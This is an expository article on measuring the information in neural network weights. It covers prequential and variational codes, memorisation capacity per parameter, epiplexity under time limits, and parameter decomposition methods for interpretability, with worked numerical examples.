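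A network is more likely to save more bits than its weights take up when there are more labels to encode. The 1.28 million ImageNet labels take 12.8 million bits without a network, while the compressed SqueezeNet file takes only 3.8 million. Suppose SqueezeNet's top prediction is right 57.5% of the time on the training photographs too. A crude code could give that prediction a probability of 57.5% and split the rest evenly among the other 999 categories. It would need about 5.2 bits per label, or 10.4 million bits in total including the weights.

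The variational code, which goes back to work by Hinton and van Camp in 1993, saves bits by describing each weight only as precisely as necessary. The sender and receiver first agree on a prior, a bell curve over the values a weight is likely to take. For each weight, the sender then specifies a second bell curve, usually a narrower one, from which the receiver can draw a value. The total cost is

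L = KL(β ‖ α) + average cost of the labels

where α is the prior, β stands for the new curves, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures in bits how far β departs from α. Blier and Ollivier used a prior with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Under that prior, a weight costs about 1.2 bits if its new curve has its centre at 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.025. If the network works only when that standard deviation is 0.0005, the weight costs 6.6 bits. A weight that makes no difference can keep the prior and costs nothing.

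The sender still has to pick particular values from the curves, and specifying them takes extra bits. Those bits can carry another message if the sender lets that message determine the choice, because the receiver can work the message out from the values. This is called the "bits-back" argument.

Variational training searches directly for the shortest code of this kind, but it worked poorly. Blier and Ollivier report the best MNIST result as 22,200 bits in one place and 24,100 in another. On CIFAR-10, the labels took 89,000 bits, compared with 166,000 without a network, and the network classified at most 66.5% of test images correctly. Blier and Ollivier could not explain the poor results. Training may have failed to find the best bell curves for the weights, or a separate bell curve for each weight may be a poor way to describe which settings work. They tried several priors and got similar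 results, so they doubt that the choice of prior was the cause.

### Training as a code

A prequential code transmits the labels in batches, without ever sending the weights. The sender encodes the first few labels without a network's predictions, and both sides train identical copies of the network on them. The sender then uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch, and both sides train again on everything sent so far. They repeat this until all the labels are sent. Both sides must share the architecture, the training code and the random seed, so that their copies stay identical. The receiver can then train the final network on the full set of labels.

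Suppose there are 1,600 labels, each with eight equally likely values, so encoding a label takes 3 bits without a network. With the final network, which was trained on all 1,600, encoding a label takes 0.25 bits on average.

| Labels sent | Labels trained on so far | Bits per label | Total bits | Bits above the final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 3.00 | 300 | 275 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 2.00 | 200 | 175 |
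| 201–400 | 200 | 1.20 | 240 | 190 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.70 | 280 | 180 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.40 | 320 | 120 |
| All | | | 1,340 | 940 |

The whole message takes 1,340 bits instead of 4,800. A receiver who already had the final network would need only 1,600 × 0.25 = 400 bits, which is 940 fewer. Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the information that the trained parameters contain about the data. On a graph of bits per label against labels sent, it is the area between the loss curve and a flat line at the final level. The more examples a network needs before it improves, the larger this area is.

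The prequential code gave by far the shortest messages in Blier and Ollivier's comparison. The figures marked "over" count the bits for the weights but leave out the bits still needed to encode the labels.

| Code | MNIST bits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
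| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The MNIST labels took 4.10 kilobits, or 0.021 times their length without a network. Classical theory would predict a much longer message. For simple statistical models with n data points, each parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits, which is 7.9 bits for MNIST. At that rate, 4,100 bits would cover only about 500 parameters, even if the labels took no bits. Deep networks don't meet the conditions of that theory, and the result shows that a large parameter count does not by itself make the message long.

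The 4,100 bits are enough to rebuild the network only if the receiver already has the training code and the 60,000 images, which take up 376 million bits uncompressed. Much of what a network learns about strokes and edges depends on the images, which the 4,100 bits don't include. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how much information the labels added to the weights.

The area under the curve also depends on how the network was trained. A large network often makes poor predictions after seeing only a few examples, and those early mistakes add to the measured information in the model. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than guessing after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length fell below that of guessing only after 5,000. Switching between models as the data grow shortens the code. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of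 the images) and normalising the network's activations also shortened it considerably, with no other change to the architecture.

### Memorised labels and useful information

Random labels show why it matters which loss one subtracts. If the 1,600 labels in the example were random, no network could predict the next one, so the message would take at least about 4,800 bits. A large network could still memorise the labels and then need almost no bits to reproduce them. The difference would be about 4,800 bits, although the network would have learned nothing that helps it label new images.

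Blier and Ollivier used variational training to fit a network to MNIST images with random labels. Sending the labels ended up taking as many bits as it would if the network were only guessing, and the weights held no information. With the true labels, the weights accounted for about half of the description length. An ordinary network that has memorised 60,000 random digit labels must hold about 199,000 bits, because anyone with the network and the images can recover the labels. Blier and Ollivier's conclusion that networks that fit random labels contain no information in their parameters is therefore true only of their variational network, which did not memorise the labels.

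In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed a measure that leaves out this kind of memorisation. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts the final network's loss on new data:

EDL = (total bits in the prequential code) − n × (final loss per item on test data)

where n is the number of training items. If the final network in the example needs 0.35 bits per label on new images, its EDL is 1,340 − 560 = 780 bits. The other 160 of the 940 bits helped only with the training labels. Random labels have an expected EDL of zero, because new ones still cost 3 bits each after training. EDL can be negative if training makes predictions on new data worse, but Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is never negative if no training step is expected to do so.

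EDL counts common patterns more heavily than rare ones. A rule that saves one bit on one input in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001 bits per training example, no matter how long the rule's description is. This makes EDL suitable for predicting average performance, but the long tail of exceptions that Lillicrap and Kording emphasise would hardly affect it, even if exceptions made up most of the full description.

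Donoway and colleagues designed EDL for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already has general abilities. It measures only what the new examples added to the weights. They report that when only a small set of parameters could change, performance suffered above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter if the model already had the skill, and above about 1 bit per trainable parameter if it had to learn the skill. The experiments are in a companion paper, and the thresholds still have no theoretical explanation.

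They also argue that a single yes-or-no label can provide more than one bit by ruling out many possible rules. This is true when the answer is surprising. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" carries 10 bits. But such answers are rare, and the average can't exceed one bit per label.

### Why more data can favour a more complex rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used description length to predict what a network will learn. Their paper, from March 2026, starts from the observation that networks tend to prefer simple functions. It proposes that a network trained on N examples behaves as if it were choosing the rule with the smallest total of

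bits for the rule + N × (bits per label when using the rule)

Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while a complex one takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The complex rule takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per label, so its total description is shorter once there are more than 2,250 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Each digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark at the edge of the image could all help predict the answer. To estimate the length of the rule for one feature, they shuffled the other features to make them useless, trained a network, and measured the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. They then trained networks on images in which the features competed, and recorded when the networks switched from relying on one feature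 to relying on another.

The predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more they used the digit's shape, which is harder to learn but more reliable. In other experiments, networks given enough data switched from shape to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but took many bits to memorise. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

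This is good evidence that the area under a loss curve measures something that affects learning. But the prediction is not fully independent of the result, because both depend on how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature. The length of a rule also depends on the learner. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, because the network has already learned some of their structure.

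### Does the code describe the weights?

A prequential code sends only labels, but the receiver also ends up with the weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the description of the weights contained in the label bits. They call the difference between the code's length and the final network's loss on the same data (940 bits in the example) the prequential regret.

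Their description uses an unusual code. Imagine keeping the training inputs fixed, drawing their labels again from the process that produced them, and retraining. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over final weights, and a code can assign the shortest descriptions to the weights that come up most often. The theorem says that

expected regret ≥ I(Y; θ | X) + E[KL(P ‖ Q)]

Here X stands for the inputs, Y for the labels and θ for the final weights. I(Y; θ | X) is the expected description length of the weights, excluding bits that only record randomness in training. P is the true distribution of the labels, and Q is the distribution that the prequential code uses. The last term is the number of extra bits the code uses because its predictions differ from the true probabilities. It can't be negative, so the regret is an upper bound on the description length.

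The main assumption is that, for every possible training set, the probability the final network assigns to its training labels is at least as large as the probability that those labels, rather than some others, led to its weights. Yang and colleagues admit that nobody can check this directly for a realistic network. They expect it to hold when a network fits its labels closely but many sets of labels would lead to the same weights, and to fail when the network fits poorly or memorises the labels so thoroughly that its weights identify them.

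The assumption is stricter than this suggests. For any given weights, the first probability adds up to at most 1 over the sets of labels that could have produced them, and the second adds up to exactly 1. The first must therefore be smaller than the second for some set of labels, unless the two are equal for every set. In a real network they will be approximately equal at best. But a weaker result holds without the assumption. The expected regret equals the two terms on the right of the inequality minus a correction for how far the final network's probabilities differ from the second distribution. The regret still bounds the description length if this correction is smaller than the waste in the prequential code. That is plausible for a network that fits its training labels closely, since the earlier networks made worse predictions.

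A more serious limitation is that the code assumes the images are already known. If the images completely determine the labels, drawing the labels again changes nothing, so training without randomness always produces the same weights, and their description length in this code is zero. Few MNIST labels are in doubt, so a bound on this length gives almost no information about how many bits someone without the images would need to write down an MNIST network.

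Yang and colleagues also tested whether the regret predicts generalisation, using 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier estimate of the information in the parameters. Three CIFAR-100 networks had a negative regret, which can't bound any description length. All three fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

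The regret needs no separate test set because each batch of labels serves as one before the network trains on it. The regret therefore already compares performance on unseen and seen data, which makes a strong correlation with the generalisation gap less surprising. Such a correlation doesn't show that the regret measures the length of the weights.

### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure capacity with random data because its information content is known exactly and no rule can shorten it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained several kinds of language model on biographies of made-up people. They found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

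Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random tokens instead. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. They trained small GPT-2-style models on larger and larger sets of sequences and counted how many bits each model saved when encoding its training data. The models memorised small sets completely. Beyond a certain set size, the bits saved stopped increasing, and Morris and colleagues took the highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25.1 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences.

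Across these models, the capacity was about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the additional bits did not add capacity. These figures are lower bounds, because another way of training might have stored more in the same weights.

Capacity also varies with the design of the network and the task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026), Song and Ye applied a similar method to small transformers that had to memorise random labels for short inputs, and measured only about 0.785 bits per parameter.

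In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues challenged the idea that capacity grows in proportion to parameter count. They generated random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". For collections of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact perfectly. They tuned the training settings for each size and showed the network every fact up to 40,000 times. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, N. Because the number of parameters in the layer grows roughly with the square of the width, it grows roughly as (log N)², much more slowly than N.

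These counts leave out the embedding table, which has a row of parameters for every subject, object and relation. The table's width grows with log N, and its number of rows grew with the number of facts. If the rows grow in proportion to N, the table grows as N log N, as fast as the information in N random facts. The whole network could then still store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter. The experiment still shows that a small layer can retrieve many facts if the table is large enough. It also supports the complaint that earlier studies may have underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly or with poorly chosen settings.

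*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates how many parameters commercial models have from how many facts they know. The probes are 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. A typical fact is the year a little-known institution was founded. A model can't work out the year by reasoning, and the year carries about 9 bits if it could be anything from 1500 to 2025. Across 93 models with published sizes, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the total count predicted knowledge better than the number in use.

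The 90% prediction interval for these estimates runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. Models that refuse questions for safety reasons may also appear smaller than they are. The estimates depend on the comparison with models of known size, and larger models have usually trained on more text as well. The storage limit contributes little, since even 1,400 facts at 9 bits each would fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

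### Stored facts and learned skills

Li argues that developers can fit better reasoning into fewer parameters but can't do the same with facts. An earlier study estimated that language models' capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to obscure facts, models of the same size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on the probes. Across 100 models, the actual gain was 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's claim that knowledge of the world takes up space that clever design can't reduce, but the claim doesn't apply to everything a network does.

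Experiments with random facts measure how much a network could store, which limits what a trained network holds but doesn't show what it holds. When the data have structure, the network can store a rule instead of separate answers. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers memorised more facts when some followed from others, for instance when a relation always held in both directions.

Song and Ye's main task shows how large the difference can be. Their networks learned division modulo a prime number p, where a divided by b is the number that, when multiplied by b, leaves remainder a on division by p. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. With p = 113, the training set contained half of the possible questions, or 6,328. At 6.85 bits per answer, memorising the answers as if they were random takes about 43,300 bits, which would need about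 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. A line of Python with about 40 characters, or 330 bits, can compute the answers to all the possible questions, including the half left out of the training set.

The smallest networks that answered nearly all the questions correctly, including new ones, had slightly fewer parameters than memorisation should have required, so their solution must have been more compact than a list of answers. But even at 0.785 bits per parameter, they took up more than 100 times as many bits as the line of Python. The smallest network that learns a skill in training can therefore be much larger than a description of the skill.

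Having room to memorise also doesn't determine whether a network will do so. Morris and colleagues trained models on real text and found that they began to generalise only once the data exceeded the models' capacity. They suggest that a full network has to share information between examples. In Song and Ye's division task, by contrast, some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set learned to answer new questions without delay, because they found the general solution before they could memorise the answers. Larger networks memorised faster, so they often fitted the training set first and answered new questions correctly only later.

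## Whether complexity should be counted in data, description length or computation

A description can be short because the reader already has most of the information, or because it leaves the reader a lot to calculate. The 4,100-bit message for the MNIST labels is short for both reasons. So two people can agree on the facts about a network but disagree about how complex it is, if one counts only the length of the description and the other also counts the data or computation it relies on.

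### Regenerating the weights

As explained earlier, anyone who repeats a network's training exactly gets the same weights. The limit this puts on their Kolmogorov complexity follows from a general rule. For any computable function f, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, because a program can contain the shortest descriptions of x and of f and then apply one to the other. If f is the training code and θ stands for the final weights, this gives

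K(θ) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

The constant c covers the instructions that fit the pieces together and does not grow with the number of weights.

AlexNet's training starts from 60 million random weights, which a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long random-looking sequence, produces from perhaps 64 bits. If the starting weights came from coin tosses instead, listing them at 32 bits each would take 1.92 billion bits, as many as the trained weights themselves, and the bound would be worthless. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so two runs with the same seed can diverge unless someone fixes or records the order.

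The bound doesn't help when the data are larger than the network. At 100 kilobytes each, the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs take up over 500 times as many bits as AlexNet's weights.

For a reader who already has the photographs, the bound is much lower:

K(θ | images) ≤ K(code) + K(labels | images) + K(seed) + c

Each label is one of 1,000 categories and takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so all the labels together take at most about 12.8 million bits. That is 1/150 the size of the weight file, or about 0.21 bits per weight. A 50-kilobyte training program would add only 400,000 bits.

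Like the MNIST figure, this is only an upper limit on what the labels added to the weights. A network whose training failed, so that it gives every photograph the same label, meets the same bound. A network can also train without labels, by filling in missing parts of pictures. Given the pictures, the code and the seed are enough to describe its weights, even if it has billions of them, but this short description doesn't mean that the network learned almost nothing.

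### A network that learned from no data

The hardest case for Lillicrap and Kording's view that a capable network's complexity comes from the world is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The original AlphaGo began by learning from human games, but AlphaZero trains its network only on games against itself. These games are output of the program, so they add nothing to the description, and the bound becomes

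K(θ) ≤ K(rules) + K(training code) + K(seed) + c

According to Finzi and colleagues, the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. At 32 bits each, 20 million parameters take up 80 megabytes. If the rules and the training code together take up 50 kilobytes, the parameters take up 1,600 times as much space.

The number of possible games doesn't determine how complicated good play is. Lillicrap and Kording write that networks for Go "reflect the complexity of the game", and they support this by counting games. With 800 moves and 100 possibilities for each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, so they argue that knowledge that halves the number is useless. But suppose two players take 800 turns between them, each time writing down a number from 1 to 100, and the higher total wins. This game also has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences of moves, yet the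 perfect strategy is to write 100 every time.

Go is a harder case because a short program could play it perfectly by searching every continuation, but it would be far too slow to use. A trained network's weights remove the need for that exhaustive search at every move. Printed tables of logarithms saved computation in the same way. Their hundreds of thousands of digits all follow from a one-line definition, but people bought the tables because working out the digits took too long.

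A capable Go network may well be large and hard to read, but the complexity of the world isn't the reason. Researchers can hope for a complete description of a capable network that leaves out stored results of calculation, because a better algorithm might make them unnecessary. Incompressible facts about the world would have to appear in every complete description.

A blog post about epiplexity, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* (dated 2025, evidently in error for 2026), gives a similar example from formal mathematics, the set of all theorems that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, would accept. A short program can list them by checking every possible string of symbols and keeping the ones Lean accepts, so by Kolmogorov's measure the whole set is probably simpler than a single photograph.

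### Limiting the observer's computation

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed counting only descriptions that an observer has time to use. For random data X of n bits, they consider every program P that can do two things within T(n) steps: calculate the probability of any given string, and draw samples from the same distribution. From these programs they choose the one, P*, that minimises

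|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and E is the average over the values X can take. The two parts of the minimum are the two quantities they define:

- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

This is the two-part code with a time limit and any program allowed as the model. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. A sequence of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can assign every sequence the same probability. For tasks such as predicting labels from images, the program receives the images as input, so its length measures only the additional information it needs to predict the labels.

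A time limit can greatly increase the measured entropy of pseudorandom numbers. Suppose a generator stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. With unlimited time, a program could run the generator on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds and give each result the same probability, so specifying the actual sequence would take only 256 bits. No real observer could try that many seeds. If the generator is secure, no fast program can do much better than treating the bits as coin tosses, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

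Adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity would not give the same result, because a short program that contains the seed can produce the million bits quickly. The observer in the new definition has to predict the bits without the seed.

The same reasoning resolves the puzzle about AlphaZero. An observer who can't search every continuation needs a longer program that contains what the search would have found, and how long it must be depends on T. An observer with enough time to repeat AlphaZero's training, which took thousands of hours on specialised processors, can use the short program consisting of the rules and the training code. The epiplexity of expert play can therefore be large only for an observer who has enough time to run the network but not to train it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, similarly argues that the epiplexity of simulated crises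 can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code.

### Simple rules that look complicated

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a rule gives each cell a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule. The team trained transformers of many sizes to take the starting row and predict the row after 48 steps.

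| Rule | Behaviour | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | repeats | low | low |
| 30 | looks random | almost none | the maximum |
| 54 | moving patterns that collide | high | medium |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the original pattern has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30 and improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training. The three rules are equally short, so a rule's length does not predict how much a network will learn from its results.

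In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others also wrote out every fourth row leading up to it. At small compute budgets, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, and both the total length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks probably learned to simulate the rule instead of memorising how its patterns behave. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more computation should usually reveal more structure.

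A network may also need structure that was absent from the process that generated its data. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first, but a reader has to predict the name from the clues. In a simple version of this, the team generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which, and gave the network the table with the entries for some symbols missing. The network learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the others from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequences did no estimating. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the network had all of it or none.

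### Data order, text and images

The total Shannon entropy of a chess game's moves and its final position is the same whichever comes first, and the total Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a small amount. Order does matter for learning, because it is easy to work out the final position from the moves but hard to do the reverse. Finzi and colleagues trained networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters on online chess games, some with the moves first and others with the position first. Putting the position first produced both higher entropy and higher epiplexity when there was enough computation, but made no difference at small compute budgets.

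They then trained 10-million-parameter versions further on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The position-first network solved about as many chess puzzles as the other network and was clearly better at judging which side stood better, on a nine-grade scale. Some of that advantage may come from a familiar format, because the judging task begins with a position, as this network's earlier training did. The puzzles are better evidence because they consist of moves, which should have favoured the other network, yet the position-first network did about as well.

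Finzi and colleagues also compared natural data at a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Text's high epiplexity may help explain why training on it improves performance on so many other tasks, although they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

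For larger datasets they relied on published formulas for how loss falls during training. Suppose the part of the loss that more data can remove falls as (D₀/D)^β, where D is the number of training tokens. With unlimited computation, the estimated epiplexity of a dataset of M tokens then approaches

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β)

With the constants used, the estimate is about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, for a trillion tokens of language and about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of raw 32 × 32 images. The language estimate is around 3% of the bits needed to encode the text.

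### How reliable the estimates are

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues trained transformers and estimated how many bits it takes to describe them. The quick method is the prequential estimate, the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. It is not rigorous, as they acknowledge, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound. The argument also does not guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

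Their more careful method, requential coding, uses two networks. A teacher trains on the real data and generates artificial examples, and a student trains on those. The sender and receiver keep identical copies of the student. Because any typical example from the teacher will do, sending one takes only about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, which is small when the two networks make similar predictions. The receiver can repeat the student's training and obtain its exact weights. The method takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than the requential one, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

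Finzi and colleagues call requential coding rigorous, while *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* calls it a plausibly better set of heuristics. Both are partly right. The method produces an actual code for the student, which gives a rigorous upper bound on the student's description length. But the definition requires the program with the shortest total description among all those that run within the time limit, and that program may not be a transformer.

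For the cellular automata, a few lines of code that simulate the rule are faster than even a tiny network. Simulating 48 steps takes 48 look-ups per cell, or 4.8 billion for a test set of 100 million cells. A network with just 3,000 parameters, at two operations per parameter for each cell, would need 600 billion operations for one pass over the same set. Under the formal definition, rules 30 and 54 should therefore both have almost no epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy when the observer has the starting row. The reported values measure what transformers learned by gradient descent when they had to predict the result without writing out intermediate steps.

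Finzi and colleagues mention restricting the definition to networks of a given design, which is closer to what they measured. They expect the choice of architecture to make little difference to most estimates, but the automata are a serious exception. A value that depends on the architecture isn't a property of the data alone, but it may still be what we want if the question is how complex a trained transformer is.

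The estimates also rise when learning is slow. In the formula above, a smaller β means the loss falls more slowly and, for large datasets, epiplexity is higher. Some of the gap between text and images could therefore reflect how well transformers suit each kind of data. The theory doesn't settle this either, because it proves only that, if secure cryptography is possible, the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to log n. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is about 40, so the claim that natural data contain billions of bits of structure depends entirely on the estimates.

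### What to supply, write down and compute

The figures below assume 20 million parameters for AlphaZero and 50 kilobytes for each program that trains a network.

| Description | What the reader must already have | Bits to write down | Computation before the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's weights | the architecture | 1.92 billion | one run of the network |
| AlexNet's labels and training code | 1.28 million photographs | about 13 million | the whole training run |
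| AlphaZero's weights for chess | the architecture | 640 million | one run of the network |
| The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training code | nothing | about 400,000 | thousands of processor-hours |
| The rules of chess and an exhaustive search | nothing | several thousand | more than anyone could finish |

The amount of data limits how much a network can have learned from outside. By that measure, AlexNet may contain a great deal and AlphaZero almost nothing. Description length measures how much someone has to store or send, and it is defined only relative to what the receiver already has. Kolmogorov complexity is the description length for a receiver with unlimited time. Epiplexity assumes a time limit, so an epiplexity value means little unless that limit is stated.

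The short descriptions of AlphaZero support Lillicrap and Kording's proposal to study the training recipe, since the recipe and a seed determine the whole network. But anyone who ran the training code to find out why the network prefers one move to another would still have the same 640 million bits to explain.

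## What decomposing a network's weights has achieved

Parameter decomposition is a direct attempt to find a short description of a network's weights. Researchers look for a way to split the weights into simple components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed for any one input. To explain an answer, someone could then examine those few components instead of all the weights.

Nobody would need to look for new parts in a network if its existing ones, such as neurons, became easier to understand as networks grew. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which people tried to make sense of single units in nine vision models, using the two most common interpretability methods. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret, and the newest models seemed even harder to interpret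 than older ones.

Transcoders find parts that are easier to interpret, but a transcoder is a new network that imitates a layer, so its features don't correspond to particular weights in the original layer. Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture and only divides up the weights.

### From full-size components to rank-one pieces

The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, dates from January 2025. It trains a set of components to add up to the network's weights, estimates how much each one contributes to the output on a given input, and keeps only the top contributors (Christensen and Smith, 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*). Each component has as many parameters as the network, so splitting 28 million weights into 1,000 components would mean storing 28 billion numbers.

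Stochastic parameter decomposition, from June 2025, uses much smaller pieces. It splits each weight matrix (a table of weights that turns one list of activations into another) into rank-one subcomponents, each of which can be generated by multiplying two lists of numbers. For example, u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 0, 1) generate a table with the rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). The subcomponent multiplies incoming activations by the numbers in v, adds up the products, and outputs u multiplied by that sum. It reads one direction in the space of activations and writes another. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-one matrix of the same shape takes only 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers to describe.

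Researchers had tried both methods mostly on toy networks. Christensen and Smith extended the stochastic one to transformers, whose attention layers copy information from one position in a text to another. Their toy transformer read a random sequence in which a special token appeared once partway through and again at the end, and it had to output the token that had followed the first appearance. To do this, the transformer must first store, at the position after the special token, which token came before. At the final position, it must then locate that earlier position and copy its token. The decomposition recovered both steps. Five of the six attention matrices needed only one subcomponent each, and the matrix that carries the copied token's identity needed 11.

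Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, which they count as a 99% reduction in size. Two subcomponents near the start of the network responded to Bryant's first and last names. Removing their directions from the weights made the model much less likely to predict "basketball", with little effect on the Woods sentence. This is good evidence that these two subcomponents matter for the fact about Bryant. But two sentences use very little of what GPT-2 has learned, so the 99% reduction doesn't show that the whole model has a short description.

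### Deciding which parts an input needs

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter method to a small but complete language model, leaving out only its embedding table, which turns tokens into activations. Their report, dated April 2026, comes mainly from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as

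W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent, and Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't cover. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations on features in superposition.

A separate network looks at the model's activations and predicts a causal importance g for every subcomponent at every position in the text. An importance of 0 means that someone could remove any fraction of the subcomponent there without affecting the output, and an importance of 1 means that they could remove none of it. To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

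m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays in full. If g is 0.4, the mask can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1. The masked network should make nearly the same predictions as the original, whatever the values of r.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five penalties, or loss terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
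| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in the output under the most damaging masks an optimiser can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | needing many subcomponents at one position |
| Frequency minimality | needing the same subcomponent at many positions |
| Size of Δ | weights that the subcomponents fail to cover |

The importance term adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

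The frequency term encourages splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. The importance term gives no reason to split it, because doing so would not reduce the number of subcomponents in use at any position. The frequency term adds a penalty of about s × log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions. The penalty is about 9,967 for one subcomponent in use at 1,000 positions, but about 8,969 in total for two in use at 500 positions each, so splitting lowers it. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by description length. Rounding errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more predictions, so its numbers have to be recorded with more bits.

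### Why the ablations are adversarial

An ablation removes part of a network to see what changes. The simplest test of a decomposition is to ablate all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once, but a bad decomposition can easily pass it. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions, their effects may cancel, so removing both changes nothing even though removing either one alone would.

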